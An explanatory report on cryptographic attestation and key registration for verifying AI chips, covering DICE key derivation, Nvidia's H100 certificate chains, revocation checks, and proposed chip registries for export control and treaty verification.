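# Key registration and encrypted attestation for verifying AI hardware

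## Attestation and the keys it depends on

Attestation is a way for a device to prove its identity and state cryptographically to a remote party. The device signs a report about itself with a secret key it holds, and the remote party checks the signature. Cloud companies already rely on attestation. Google, for example, uses it to look for compromised chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In recent years, AI policy researchers have proposed that governments or treaty partners use attestation to check claims about AI chips they have no other convenient way to inspect.

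Before the first attestation report arrives, the manufacturer must give the verifier the information it needs to recognise a genuine chip's reports. This step is called key registration. Encrypted attestation also prevents outsiders from reading the report in transit.

### Why anyone wants proof from a distant chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying very large matrices. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centres, has 80 billion transistors, and a leading developer may use more than 100,000 H100s to train its models. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* why regulators are interested in the hardware. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict sales of the chips, and the number of arithmetic operations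 gives a rough measure of what a developer is building. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and send anywhere.

Location is the most immediately useful claim to attest. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. An exporter knows where it shipped a chip, but officials have no accurate and reliable source on where the chip runs after that, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The Chip Security Act would require a way to find out where chips are. It is under consideration for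 the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Regulators also want to know how much computing a developer has done. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but developers supply the figures themselves. Ansari found that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking them. Signed readings from a counter inside each chip could provide one. A developer could still submit accurate readings from half its chips and omit the rest, so O'Gara and colleagues also want proof of which accelerators were connected to one another during a training run.

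The other claims depend on firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. A counter reading, for example, is only as reliable as the firmware that reads the counter. A more ordinary reason to attest firmware is to confirm that a whole fleet of machines has installed a fix. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind several hardware security standards, recommends this, particularly where the flaw itself could make a device misreport its own state.

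Treaty partners would ask for all of this at once, and they would have less reason to believe each other. If each side suspects the other of secretly breaking an agreement on AI development, both have a reason to break it first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes chips that can make verifiable claims about their past and future behaviour, and argues that their advantages would be most distinctive in international governance. However, in Ansari's survey of twenty hardware mechanisms, those that treaty verification most needs, such as on-chip compute metering, are the least mature.

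### Manufacturer, owner and verifier

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the technical standards of the internet, issued a general vocabulary for attestation in 2023 as RFC 9334. In it, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, assign a role to each participant according to what it produces and consumes:

- The Attester produces evidence, meaning a set of claims about itself.
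- The Verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and issues a result.
- The Relying Party uses that result to make a decision, such as whether to grant access.
- The Endorser vouches that the Attester can collect claims and sign them properly.
- The Reference Value Provider supplies the values that good evidence should match, such as the hash of an approved version of the firmware.

In AI hardware, the chip is the Attester. The manufacturer is normally both the Endorser and the Reference Value Provider, since it made the chip and wrote the firmware. The Verifier might be a regulator, an international inspectorate or the manufacturer itself. A regulator that checks the evidence and then acts on it is also the Relying Party, which the architecture permits. Someone has to act on the results because, as the Trusted Computing Group notes, a Verifier that only logs them where nobody reads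 them has no effect on security.

RFC 9334 has no role for the device's owner, the party that physically holds and operates the chip. (Its "Verifier Owner" and "Relying Party Owner" are administrators who set policy.) The device's owner appears only in the discussion of security, where Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases the user or owner must be unable to extract the keys. That treatment is reasonable for a network of office laptops, but in the verification of AI chips the owner is the party whose conduct is in question.

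### The cryptographic building blocks

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output under a sound modern function. A chip can therefore report a hash of its firmware, called a measurement, and the verifier can compare it with an approved value instead of examining the firmware.

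Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble a message and to unscramble it. It is fast, and the H100 has dedicated circuits that use it to encrypt traffic with the host computer. The difficulty is getting the key to both parties without anyone else learning it.

Public-key encryption avoids that difficulty with a pair of keys. The holder publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Encryption doesn't prove who sent the message, because anyone could have encrypted it.

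A digital signature supplies the missing proof. The holder of a private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits that message and no other. The private key never leaves its holder, and seeing one signature does not enable anyone else to produce the next. A serial number alone would give much weaker assurance, because a cheat can copy it after seeing it once. Mobile networks face this problem when they compare each phone's identification number with a list of stolen phones.

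A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with a shared key. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver computes the tag again and compares. This takes less computation than a signature, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one. In a dispute between governments, a verifier could therefore fabricate a chip's answers, and a third party shown the tag could not tell whether the chip or the verifier had produced it.

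A nonce is an unpredictable number used once. The verifier sends one with each challenge and requires the answer to include it, so an answer prepared earlier will fail.

The notation is as follows:

- sk and pk are a chip's private key and public key.
- K is a secret key that the chip and the verifier share.
- N is a nonce.
- m is the report, containing whatever the chip asserts about itself.
- m ‖ N means m followed by N, treated as a single message.
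- σ = Sign(sk, m ‖ N) is a signature over the report and the nonce.
- t = MAC(K, m ‖ N) is the corresponding tag.

### The simplest challenge and response

Suppose that a chip generated its own pair (sk, pk) in the factory, and that the manufacturer gave pk to the verifier together with the chip's serial number. The exchange then runs like this:

1. The verifier chooses a fresh N and sends it to the chip.
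2. The chip gathers its report m, for example a hash of the running firmware and the current value of a compute counter.
3. The chip computes σ = Sign(sk, m ‖ N) and returns m and σ.
4. The verifier looks up the registered pk and checks σ against the m it received and the N it sent. If the check fails, it rejects the answer.
5. If the check succeeds, the verifier compares m with its reference values and decides whether the chip complies.

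If the chip and the verifier share a key K, the steps are the same, except that the chip returns t instead of σ and the verifier recomputes t using K.

A successful check in step 4 establishes that some holder of sk signed exactly this report after the verifier chose N, but not that the contents of m are equally recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device may record a value when it starts up and sign it much later. For example, a chip that measured its firmware three weeks ago can return a fresh signature over the old hash, and if the firmware has changed since then, the report is false. The nonce cannot prevent this, so the chip's designer has to make sure that every value still holds at the moment of signing.

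A valid signature shows that some holder of the private key sk signed the report. Concluding that a particular chip signed it requires three further assumptions. The key must exist only on that chip. The part of the chip that signs must be isolated from the part it measures, since otherwise modified firmware could report itself as unmodified. The registered public key pk must also belong to a genuine chip, since an attacker who added their own key to the manufacturer's records could produce signatures that verify correctly without coming from a genuine chip.

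A verifier can decide which keys to trust in several ways. It may hold the manufacturer's own key and use a certificate chain to accept any chip whose public key the manufacturer has signed. It may instead keep a database of individual public keys, or a closely guarded list of symmetric keys. Relying on the manufacturer's key scales well but extends trust to every device the manufacturer vouches for, whereas a list of individual keys limits trust to the devices on it. RFC 9334 calls this choice critical to the security of the whole system but does not standardise it. The strength of an AI verification scheme therefore depends a good deal on decisions left to its designers.

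### The owner as adversary

The owner of an AI chip under verification controls the building it sits in, supplies its electricity, runs its host computer, and carries every message between the chip and the verifier. The owner can also take the chip to a laboratory, strip off its packaging, disturb its power supply or clock until it makes errors, and try to deduce its key from its electricity consumption or radio emissions. Ordinary network security addresses a different threat, in which a third party sits on the line between two parties who trust their own machines and want the connection to work, such as a bank and its customer.

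Most existing products were designed to counter a different threat. The H100 already has keys fused into it at manufacture and can produce signed reports, but such features are sold to protect a customer's data in somebody else's data centre. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner who manages to read sk can load it into a second chip, keep that chip at the approved address to answer challenges, and run the original somewhere else.

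IAPS presents location verification as a way for owners to make credible claims of their own, which honest exporters and cloud companies may welcome. But cryptography cannot make a chip respond if its owner unplugs the network cable, so a scheme needs a rule for chips that stop reporting. IAPS suggests treating this as a reason to investigate.

The strength of protection needed depends on how much an owner would spend on cheating and how much it fears discovery. *Secure, Governable Chips* distinguishes three contexts on this basis: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. An adversary here is anyone trying to defeat the mechanism, including an otherwise law-abiding company that wants to avoid a regulation. IAPS added examples and a matching level of protection for each context.

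| Level | Behaviour of the attacker | Examples | Typical use | Protection required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very averse to discovery | US technology companies | Domestic regulation | Basic security measures |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends substantial sums but still wants to avoid discovery | International shell companies; companies with suspicious ties to hostile governments | Export controls on large international companies | Exceptionally secure hardware or software |
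| Openly adversarial | Spends very large sums and is indifferent to discovery | Rogue states and their intelligence agencies | The hardest export-control cases and treaty verification | Provably secure hardware or software |

Fear of discovery provides much of the deterrence in the first two rows. Where a state or other actor has that fear, a chip doesn't have to be impossible to open, as long as opening it leaves a mark that an inspector will later find. CNAS considers such tamper-evidence potentially sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. Ansari goes further, arguing that it is the right standard for AI verification in general, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitor declared nuclear material. That seems reasonable for a state that values the treaty it has signed. It offers little protection against a state that is ready to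 leave, and a state can move from the second row to the third without any change in its technical capability.

The requirement in the bottom row probably can't be met literally. O'Gara and colleagues think exhaustive proofs are unlikely to be feasible for every component under every relevant condition, and suggest concentrating on the most critical parts. A more practical test is whether breaking one chip costs more than the cheating is worth, and whether the work of breaking one also breaks all the others.

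Attacks on the simplest exchange take four main forms. In interception, an outsider reads m on its way to the verifier and could learn, for example, that a data centre runs firmware with a known weakness. In a replay, the owner resends an old genuine answer, hoping the verifier will accept it as new. In a relay, a machine at the declared site passes the live challenge to the genuine chip somewhere else and returns its answer. Every signature is valid, so the delay may be the only sign of the relay. In forgery, an attacker produces a valid answer without the genuine chip, using either a stolen copy of its key or a false key that the attacker has registered.

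## How a device key is created and stored in the chip

The factory decides how to make a chip's secret key and where to store it, which largely determines whether the key exists only on that chip. The first instructions the chip runs after power-on also affect this, because they read the key and then control whether later software can reach it.

### Generating the key inside or outside the chip

OpenTitan is an open-source design for security chips, and its *Device Attestation* describes two methods the factory can use, self-generation and injection. In self-generation, the chip generates random numbers with its own circuits, computes its key pair and exports only the public key for the manufacturer to certify. In injection, a separate machine makes the secrets and the certificate and copies them into the chip. That machine usually contains a hardware security module, a certified computer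 built to protect keys, and it can produce good secrets much faster than the chip can.

O'Gara and colleagues prefer the first method. If the factory generates a key outside the chip, copies it in and then deletes the original, the scheme's security depends on that deletion. Anyone who kept a copy could forge the chip's results without touching the chip. A treaty partner would have particular reason to worry, because it would have to trust that neither a foreign manufacturer nor its government had kept the keys.

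Apple already generates keys on the chip at very large scale. Its phones contain a Secure Enclave, a security processor isolated from the main one. According to Apple (2026), a random number generator inside the enclave has produced the root key during manufacture since the A9 chip. Software running entirely within the enclave then writes the key to fuses. The key is never visible outside the device, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can store it.

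Estonia's national identity card shows the risk of relying on a manufacturer's promise to generate keys inside the chip. The contract with the manufacturer, Gemalto, required each card to generate its own keys and never release the private ones. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, examined the public certificates and found that Gemalto had sometimes generated keys outside the chip. In several cases it had put the same private key into different people's cards, so the holders could impersonate each other. Postimees reported in *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* that 74,581 cards had externally generated keys. Gemalto probably did this to save time, since a card can take minutes to generate a key. An audit found that the police agency issuing the cards had not known. Gemalto denied any violation, and nobody reported misuse, but one of the investigators doubted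 that anyone could establish whether keys had been stolen.

Generating keys on the chip is insecure if the chip's generator is flawed. In 2017 researchers in the Czech Republic announced a flaw in a software library used in Infineon's security chips. CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017) explains that an attacker could compute the private half of a key pair made for RSA, a long-established public-key algorithm. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, the attacker needed only the public key. Manufacturers give out that key at registration. Only keys that the library had generated were weak, so RSA keys imported from a sound outside source would have been safe.

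Estonia's ID cards also used the affected chips. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, the authorities decided to update the certificates of 760,000 cards. They could not load better keys from outside, because the cards' legal standing depended on generating the keys on the card. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* describes how they instead switched from RSA to elliptic-curve cryptography, another family of public-key algorithms that the same chip supported. This repair would not have been possible if the key pair had been permanently burned into the chip.

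A manufacturer can reduce both risks by combining randomness from two places. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a published set of design rules for device keys, describes a scheme in which the chip contributes at least 256 random bits and the factory injects at least 256 more, different for each device. At every start-up the chip computes its device key from the two:

device key = KDF(internal randomness, external randomness)

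A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way function that turns secret input into a key. A factory that secretly kept its half of the input could not compute the key from that half alone, and if the generator on the chip were weak, the factory's half would still protect the key. The protection fails only if the same chip has both problems.

Google's rules also cover the case where the factory fails to give a chip a secret. Such a chip uses a string of zeros instead, so the factory tests that the finished chip's outputs differ from those zeros would give. Without that test, a chip could leave the factory with a key that anybody could calculate.

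Generating keys on the chip seems a good choice for AI hardware, but a verifier would have trouble confirming that it took place. According to Postimees, the off-chip generation in Estonia was discovered because two cards had the same public key. Investigators then found the other affected cards because RSA keys carry statistical traces of the program that generated them. Elliptic-curve keys, which OpenTitan, for example, uses for attestation, carry no such traces if the generator is sound. Comparing public keys would still reveal duplicates across chips, but not a copy of a private key that the factory had kept. The verifier would therefore need to inspect the production line, or at least the design of the circuit that generates the key.

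### Fuses, separate chips and silicon variation

Apple and Nvidia both store their device keys in fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that the factory can alter once and nobody can reset. The pattern of altered and unaltered fuses encodes the key. The key survives a loss of power, and software can't replace it. But this permanence also helps an attacker with laboratory equipment, because the pattern remains in the silicon even when the chip is off.

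Another option is to hold the key in a separate security module. O'Gara and colleagues note that such a module is small and does little besides encrypting, signing and checking signatures. It therefore has less room for flaws, and engineers have a better chance of proving mathematically that it resists known classes of attack. It also shares less hardware with the main processor, where a program can sometimes infer a secret from the timing of shared circuits. However, if false readings reach the module from the accelerator, it will still produce a valid signature over them.

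A module on its own piece of silicon can also be separated from its accelerator. An owner could unsolder it and fit it to another board, moving the identity without extracting any key. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing the components, so that each one checks the other's identifier and stops working if the identifier does not match.

The third option is to store no key, so there is none to read while the chip is off. Chips from the same production line differ slightly in ways that the factory cannot control. A circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF) measures those differences and uses them to regenerate the same secret at each start-up. One common type uses the pattern of zeros and ones that appears in memory cells when the chip powers on.

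O'Gara and colleagues point out that that type of PUF doesn't protect the rest of the chip from tampering. They are more interested in a PUF that measures the protective enclosure around the hardware. Drilling through the enclosure changes the measurements, so the PUF produces the wrong key and anything encrypted with the original key becomes unreadable. Because the protection is in the material, it needs no battery while the hardware is in transit. Once the key has been regenerated, the same sensors can detect intrusion and trigger the key's deletion. However, most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, and an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out hundreds of watts of heat per chip.

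### Secure boot on Nvidia's Hopper

Wherever the key is stored, part of the chip has to read it before any other software runs. That part is the root of trust, which the verifier must trust without further proof. It normally includes boot code that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the silicon. In secure boot, this code checks the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next.

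Nvidia has published little about how this works on Hopper, the chip design behind the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's drivers and an H100 and comparing what they saw with patents, talks and a post by an Nvidia engineer on a developer forum. Their account of the start-up runs as follows:

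1. On servers that have one, a separate security controller outside the GPU checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU. The FSP's permanent boot code checks the same firmware.
2. The driver on the host computer tells the FSP where to find the first firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU. It also passes along the hashes, public keys and signatures that go with that firmware.
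3. The FSP copies the firmware into the GPU, verifies Nvidia's signature and lets it run.
4. This first firmware loads the GSP's main program, verifies it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts a further security processor, SEC2.

In AI verification, the owner controls the host computer, which delivers the firmware in step 2. The signature check prevents the owner from substituting its own firmware, but not necessarily from delivering an old version that Nvidia signed before discovering a flaw in it. To detect this, the verifier needs to know which signed version is running.

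Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into the fuses of each Hopper GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key pair by combining the secret in its fuses with measurements of particular firmware. It uses the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the new public key, and the new private key to sign attestation reports.

Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor handles attestation. According to Nvidia's patents, SEC2 handles it and only SEC2 can read the identity key, but an Nvidia talk assigned attestation to the FSP. Gu and colleagues argue that the answer makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is fair for a cloud customer who already trusts Nvidia. But an inspector from a rival government would want to confirm that no other circuit can reach the key, which would be very hard without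 knowing which circuit uses it.

### Deriving an attestation key from the firmware

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is the industry scheme for mixing a device key with firmware measurements. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), after each reset the engine measures the first firmware, combines the measurement with the device key through a one-way function, and cuts off access to the device key until the next reset. The firmware starts only after these steps, and it receives the combined value but not the device key. Apple similarly generates certain keys in its phones from the root key and a hash of the enclave's operating system.

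The standard leaves the choice of one-way function to the manufacturer. Let D be the device key, F the firmware and H a hash function. The two forms that it offers are

s = H(D ‖ H(F)) or s = HMAC(D, H(F)),

where s is the derived secret and HMAC is a message authentication code built from a hash function. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the second form protects D better, because a plain hash provides only about half as many bits of security for the same length of output. In either case, no key derived from D can be stronger than D itself.

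Google's rules add the steps that lead from the derived secret to a usable key. Slightly simplified, the whole derivation is:

1. h = H(F). The engine measures the firmware.
2. s = HMAC(D, h). It computes the derived secret.
3. (skᴅ, pkᴅ) = KeyGen(D). It computes the chip's permanent identity key pair from the device key, and then locks D.
4. (skꜰ, pkꜰ) = KeyGen(s). It computes a second key pair, specific to this firmware.
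5. C = Sign(skᴅ, pkꜰ ‖ h). The identity key signs a certificate that ties the second public key to the measurement.
6. The engine destroys skᴅ and starts F, handing over s and C.

KeyGen always gives the same output for the same input, so the chip derives the same keys every time it starts with the same firmware and does not need to store them. In Hopper, the second pair is the attestation key itself. Google's stricter rules allow the second pair only to certify a separate attestation key.

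Firmware may be millions of bytes long, but changing any one of them produces an unrelated key pair. As a simplified example, suppose that the firmware is a single byte, the letter "a". Its hash under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, begins ca978112. Changing the byte to "b" gives a hash that begins 3e23e816. The two hashes have no recognisable similarity, and HMAC turns them into unrelated secrets, which produce unrelated key pairs.

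Suppose that an owner alters one byte of the routine that reads a chip's compute counter and gets the altered firmware past the signature check. The root of trust measures the altered version and derives a different attestation key. The chip issues a valid certificate for this key, but the certificate contains the hash of the altered firmware, which is not on the verifier's list of approved values. The altered firmware cannot sign with the old key, because calculating that key requires D, which the engine locked before the firmware started.

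A legitimate security update changes the attestation key in the same way. The verifier therefore needs the hash of each new version before any chip installs it, or it will reject honest owners.

Google's rules make the key depend on the chip's configuration, the authority whose signatures it accepts and a one-byte operating mode, as well as its firmware. The operating mode distinguishes normal operation from debugging, so an owner who restarts a chip with its debugging port open gets a different key from the one the chip uses in normal operation, even if the firmware is identical.

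The DICE standard allows the manufacturer to update the engine itself through a secure process. The engine doesn't measure its own code, so an update normally leaves all the derived keys unchanged, and the verifier would see no difference. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that customers must trust the update process. This matters more for treaty verification than for ordinary use. Governments that do not trust the manufacturer's home country would have reason to insist on the other version the standard permits, in which nobody can alter the engine after manufacture.

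### Layered keys in BlueField-3 and OpenTitan

A chip usually starts several pieces of firmware in sequence, and DICE can cover all of them. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, the secret derived for one stage replaces the device key in the calculation for the next. A change at any stage therefore alters every later key but none of the earlier ones. Each stage also signs a certificate for the next.

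Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card for data centres, is a commercial example. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* numbers the card's certificates from L1 to L6. The first three are the same for every card and come with its software. The factory writes L4 to write-protected memory. The card generates new L5 and L6 certificates at each start-up and keeps them in memory that loses its contents without power. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The private key for L6 signs the card's measurements. If a verifier finds a familiar hash in L5 but an unfamiliar one in L6, the change is in the firmware that runs after the first stage.

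OpenTitan divides the layers between two parties as well as between stages. The Creator Identity belongs to the chip's maker, which generates it in the factory. Its certificate authenticates the hardware and includes hashes of the permanent boot code and of the second boot stage, which the maker signs. The Owner Identity belongs to whoever controls the chip now. The chip creates it when ownership changes, and again after certain changes to the owner's bootloader, the first program signed by the owner rather than the maker. The Creator Identity signs the certificate for the Owner Identity, and the Owner Identity signs the certificate for the key that produces everyday attestations.

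The maker's key, called the Creator Identity, is rarely in memory because a normal start-up does not derive it. If the chip needs a new Owner Identity certificate, it has to restart with a special command, derive the Creator Identity during the second boot stage, sign the certificate and wipe the key before the owner's bootloader runs. According to OpenTitan, the chip must erase the second stage's secrets because it cannot isolate them from the software that runs afterwards.

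This arrangement suits a company that wants assurance about its own machines, and the company can even certify the Owner Identity under its own root key. It suits AI verification less well, because the owner writes and signs the bootloader that handles the private half of the Owner Identity. A dishonest owner could write a bootloader that copies the key out, then sign attestations for software that the chip never ran. The standard Owner Identity certificate might not reveal this, since it describes the bootloader by its version and a software tag, while the maker's certificate contains hashes. A verifier that adopted OpenTitan would need someone other than the owner to approve the bootloader, and would need to reject any certificate chain that ended at the owner's root.

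Nvidia's BlueField-3 lets customers add their own certificate chains alongside the built-in one. Nvidia's separate root-of-trust chips, however, accept only certificates that lead back to an Nvidia root, according to Nvidia (2025).

### What the root of trust must never do

First, the device key, D, must never be exported. Under DICE, only the engine may read it, and an attempt to read it while a debugging port is open must fail or return an unrelated value such as zeros. Anyone who obtains D can use a laptop to compute HMAC(D, H(F)) for the approved firmware and derive the matching attestation key. The chip can then run any code while the laptop signs reports that appear to come from the approved firmware. Updating the firmware doesn't fix this, because the same person can repeat the calculation for every later version.

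A leaked derived secret does less damage, because it lets an attacker impersonate the chip running only one particular version of the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group suggests issuing a new firmware version, which gives the chip a new secret and may also fix the bug that caused the leak. This works only if the verifier stops accepting the old version.

Keeping the key inside the chip is not enough if the host computer can choose what the key signs. Apple's enclave lets software have data encrypted or decrypted with keys that the software cannot read, which is sensible for protecting files. If a signing key were available on the same terms, the owner could write a false report that the chip runs approved firmware and has done almost no computing, have the chip sign it, and send it to the verifier. Or the owner could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, have the chip certify it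 as an attestation key, and then sign reports without the chip. Google's rules guard against this by allowing the identity keys to sign only certificates, which the boot code fills in from its own measurements.

The same rules forbid any stage of firmware from using its secret on behalf of a later stage. If an early stage calculated derived secrets on request, altered firmware running afterwards could submit the hash of the approved version and receive that version's secret. This would defeat the purpose of the derivation, even though no key in the fuses would be exposed.

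An attestation key can't be quite as restricted, because each report has to include a nonce that arrives through the owner's host. To be safe, the chip should put the nonce in a fixed place in the report and fill in every other field itself. If the chip signed the nonce by itself, the host could submit a complete fake report as the nonce and get it signed, which would let the owner forge any measurement.

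## Registering public keys with certificates and chip registries

Without registration, a verifier could not tell a real chip's public key from one an owner generated on a laptop. The manufacturer can vouch for the real keys through certificate chains that lead back to its root key, or through a list of individual keys.

### Nvidia's five certificates

A certificate contains a public key, a description of whoever holds the corresponding private key, and the signature of a party that vouches that the key belongs to that holder. To check the signature, a verifier needs the signer's public key, which may come in another certificate. The certificates form a chain that ends at a key the verifier already trusts. Gu and colleagues extracted a chain of five certificates from an H100.

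| Certificate | What the signer vouches for | Signer | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation Certificate | This attestation key belongs to this chip, running this firmware | The chip's Device Identity Key | The GPU |
| Device Identity Certificate | This Device Identity Key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU | Nvidia's provisioning key | The GPU |
| Provisioner Certificate | This provisioning key may certify chips | Nvidia's key for the chip model | The driver |
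| Model Certificate | This key may authorise provisioners for the model | Nvidia's root key | The driver |
| Root Certificate | Nothing beyond itself | Nvidia's root key | The verifier's own copy |

The verifier checks the Model Certificate with the root key, checks the Provisioner Certificate with the key in the Model Certificate, and continues down the chain to the attestation key, which it uses to check the report. Nvidia's software checks the links in the opposite order, with the same result. It also compares the firmware identifier in the Attestation Certificate with the report, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists the checks the software records.

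Nvidia (2026) describes how it divides the keys for its switch trays, the units that connect GPUs within a rack. An internal company service manages the root key, headquarters holds the key for the product, and each manufacturing facility has its own provisioning keys. Factories therefore don't need access to the root key, as they would if it signed every device key directly. If Nvidia treats GPUs the same way, a thief at one factory could steal that factory's keys but not the root key.

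The driver, which runs on the owner's computer, supplies the upper three certificates. A Root Certificate is signed only with its own key, so anyone can make one. A dishonest owner could create a false root, sign a false Model Certificate with it and continue the chain down to a key on a laptop, and every signature would verify. Nvidia's verifier therefore discards the Root Certificate it receives and uses its own stored copy. The false Model Certificate then fails verification, because the owner does not have Nvidia's private root key.

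This works only if the stored copy is correct. *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* gives fingerprints (hashes) of the root and intermediate certificates for Nvidia's switch trays, so a verifier can check its own copies against them. The verifier should get the fingerprints through a channel that the owner does not control.

### Asking whether a certificate is still good

A certificate's signature stays valid even if the manufacturer loses confidence in the key, so the manufacturer needs a separate way to withdraw it. Expiry dates help little with hardware. OpenTitan's device certificates, for instance, expire on the last day of the year 9999. Nvidia instead runs a service for checking whether a certificate has been revoked, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which is also used on the web. Its verification software checks each certificate in the chain this way before it requests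 a report from the chip.

Nvidia's *API Documentation* sets out the exchange:

1. The verifier sends the certificate's serial number, hashes of the issuer's name and key, and optionally a nonce.
2. The service finds the certificate's status, which is good, revoked or unknown.
3. The service returns the status with the time and the period for which the reply is valid, and signs the whole reply.
4. The verifier checks the signature and, if it sent a nonce, checks that the same nonce came back.

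In Nvidia's sample exchange, the reply is valid for 24 hours and the sample command leaves out the nonce. An owner who relayed such a query could save a "good" reply and hand it over within those 24 hours, even if Nvidia had since revoked the certificate. A nonce prevents this, and *GPU Claims* includes a check that the nonce matches. A verifier of AI chips could also query the service over its own connection, so that the owner never handles the reply.

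The key that signs the replies needs protection too. In the sample, its certificate lasts three years and carries a standard marker that exempts it from revocation checks. Without the exemption, the verifier would have to query the service about the service's own key, creating an endless loop. However, anyone who stole that key could sign "good" for the certificates it covers until its own certificate expired, unless verifiers learned of the theft some other way.

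When the service reports a revoked GPU certificate, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device and replace it. This advice suits a customer worried about its data, but an owner who wants to escape verification might welcome revocation, because the chip still computes and the verifier no longer accepts its reports. The scheme's rules would need to require the owner to surrender the chip or open the site to inspection.

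### Keeping a list of individual keys

OpenTitan lets a manufacturer register keys without a certificate authority. The chip's Creator Identity signs its own certificate, which by itself shows only that somebody holds the matching private key, so the verifier looks for the public key in a device registry. According to OpenTitan, this lets the manufacturer revoke certificates at a finer level and replace a certificate in the field if an emergency update to the second boot stage invalidates the old one.

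OpenTitan acknowledges that a registry must be trusted as much as a certificate authority. Only authenticated parties may add certificates, and a chip's owner must be able to verify the registry's identity and query it over a secure connection. Without a shared registry, the buyer of a used chip may have to rely on a certificate that the seller provides.

A registry can also record who should have an AI chip and where it should be, whereas a valid certificate chain establishes only that Nvidia made it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database that starts at manufacture and records each chip's serial number, ownership history, declared use, location and transfers. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, create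 a registry of serial numbers and owners. BIS already receives information on quantities and end users in licence applications and export filings, but these show what exporters have shipped over time, not what is at a site today.

An entry in a registry that also stored keys might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Key hash | 7b1e…c04d | Recognising the chip's answers |
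| Serial number | 1654-0923-1187 | Matching the label and the export papers |
| Model | H100, 80 GB | Choosing the right reference values |
| Buyer | Example Cloud Ltd | Finding the party responsible |
| Declared site | Data hall 2, Singapore | Comparing with the measured location |
| Status | In service since 3 March 2026 | Deciding whether to expect an answer |

The key hash should come from the chip's permanent identity key because the attestation key changes with every firmware update. When the chip answers a challenge, the verifier hashes the identity key it receives and looks up the hash in the registry. It then uses the identity key to check the Attestation Certificate and the attestation key to check the report, so it doesn't need Nvidia's root key.

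### An entry from factory to scrapyard

The manufacturer would create the entry in the factory, when the chip exports its public key. The buyer and site come later and are harder to record. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through distributors and a large, scattered network of small resellers.

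*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that governments could require producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers. Resellers have the weakest reason to comply. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for a chip once a reseller has it, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert it. Foreign resellers are liable themselves, but Avellar and Grunewald note that tracing a chip through a foreign company's records may be impractical without its government's help. A registry could help by keeping the seller's name on the chip's entry until the buyer confirms receipt, so that a reseller that failed to report a sale would remain responsible for the chip.

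During resale, a chip is switched off for a time and cannot answer challenges. IAPS therefore includes reports of resale and decommissioning in its location verification scheme. The status field would show that the chip is in transit and the date by which it should answer from its new site.

Large data centres routinely replace GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. At that rate, a developer with 100,000 GPUs would replace about 450 a year, more than one a day. Each new GPU has a new key, so the registry needs a new entry for it and a record of where the old GPU went.

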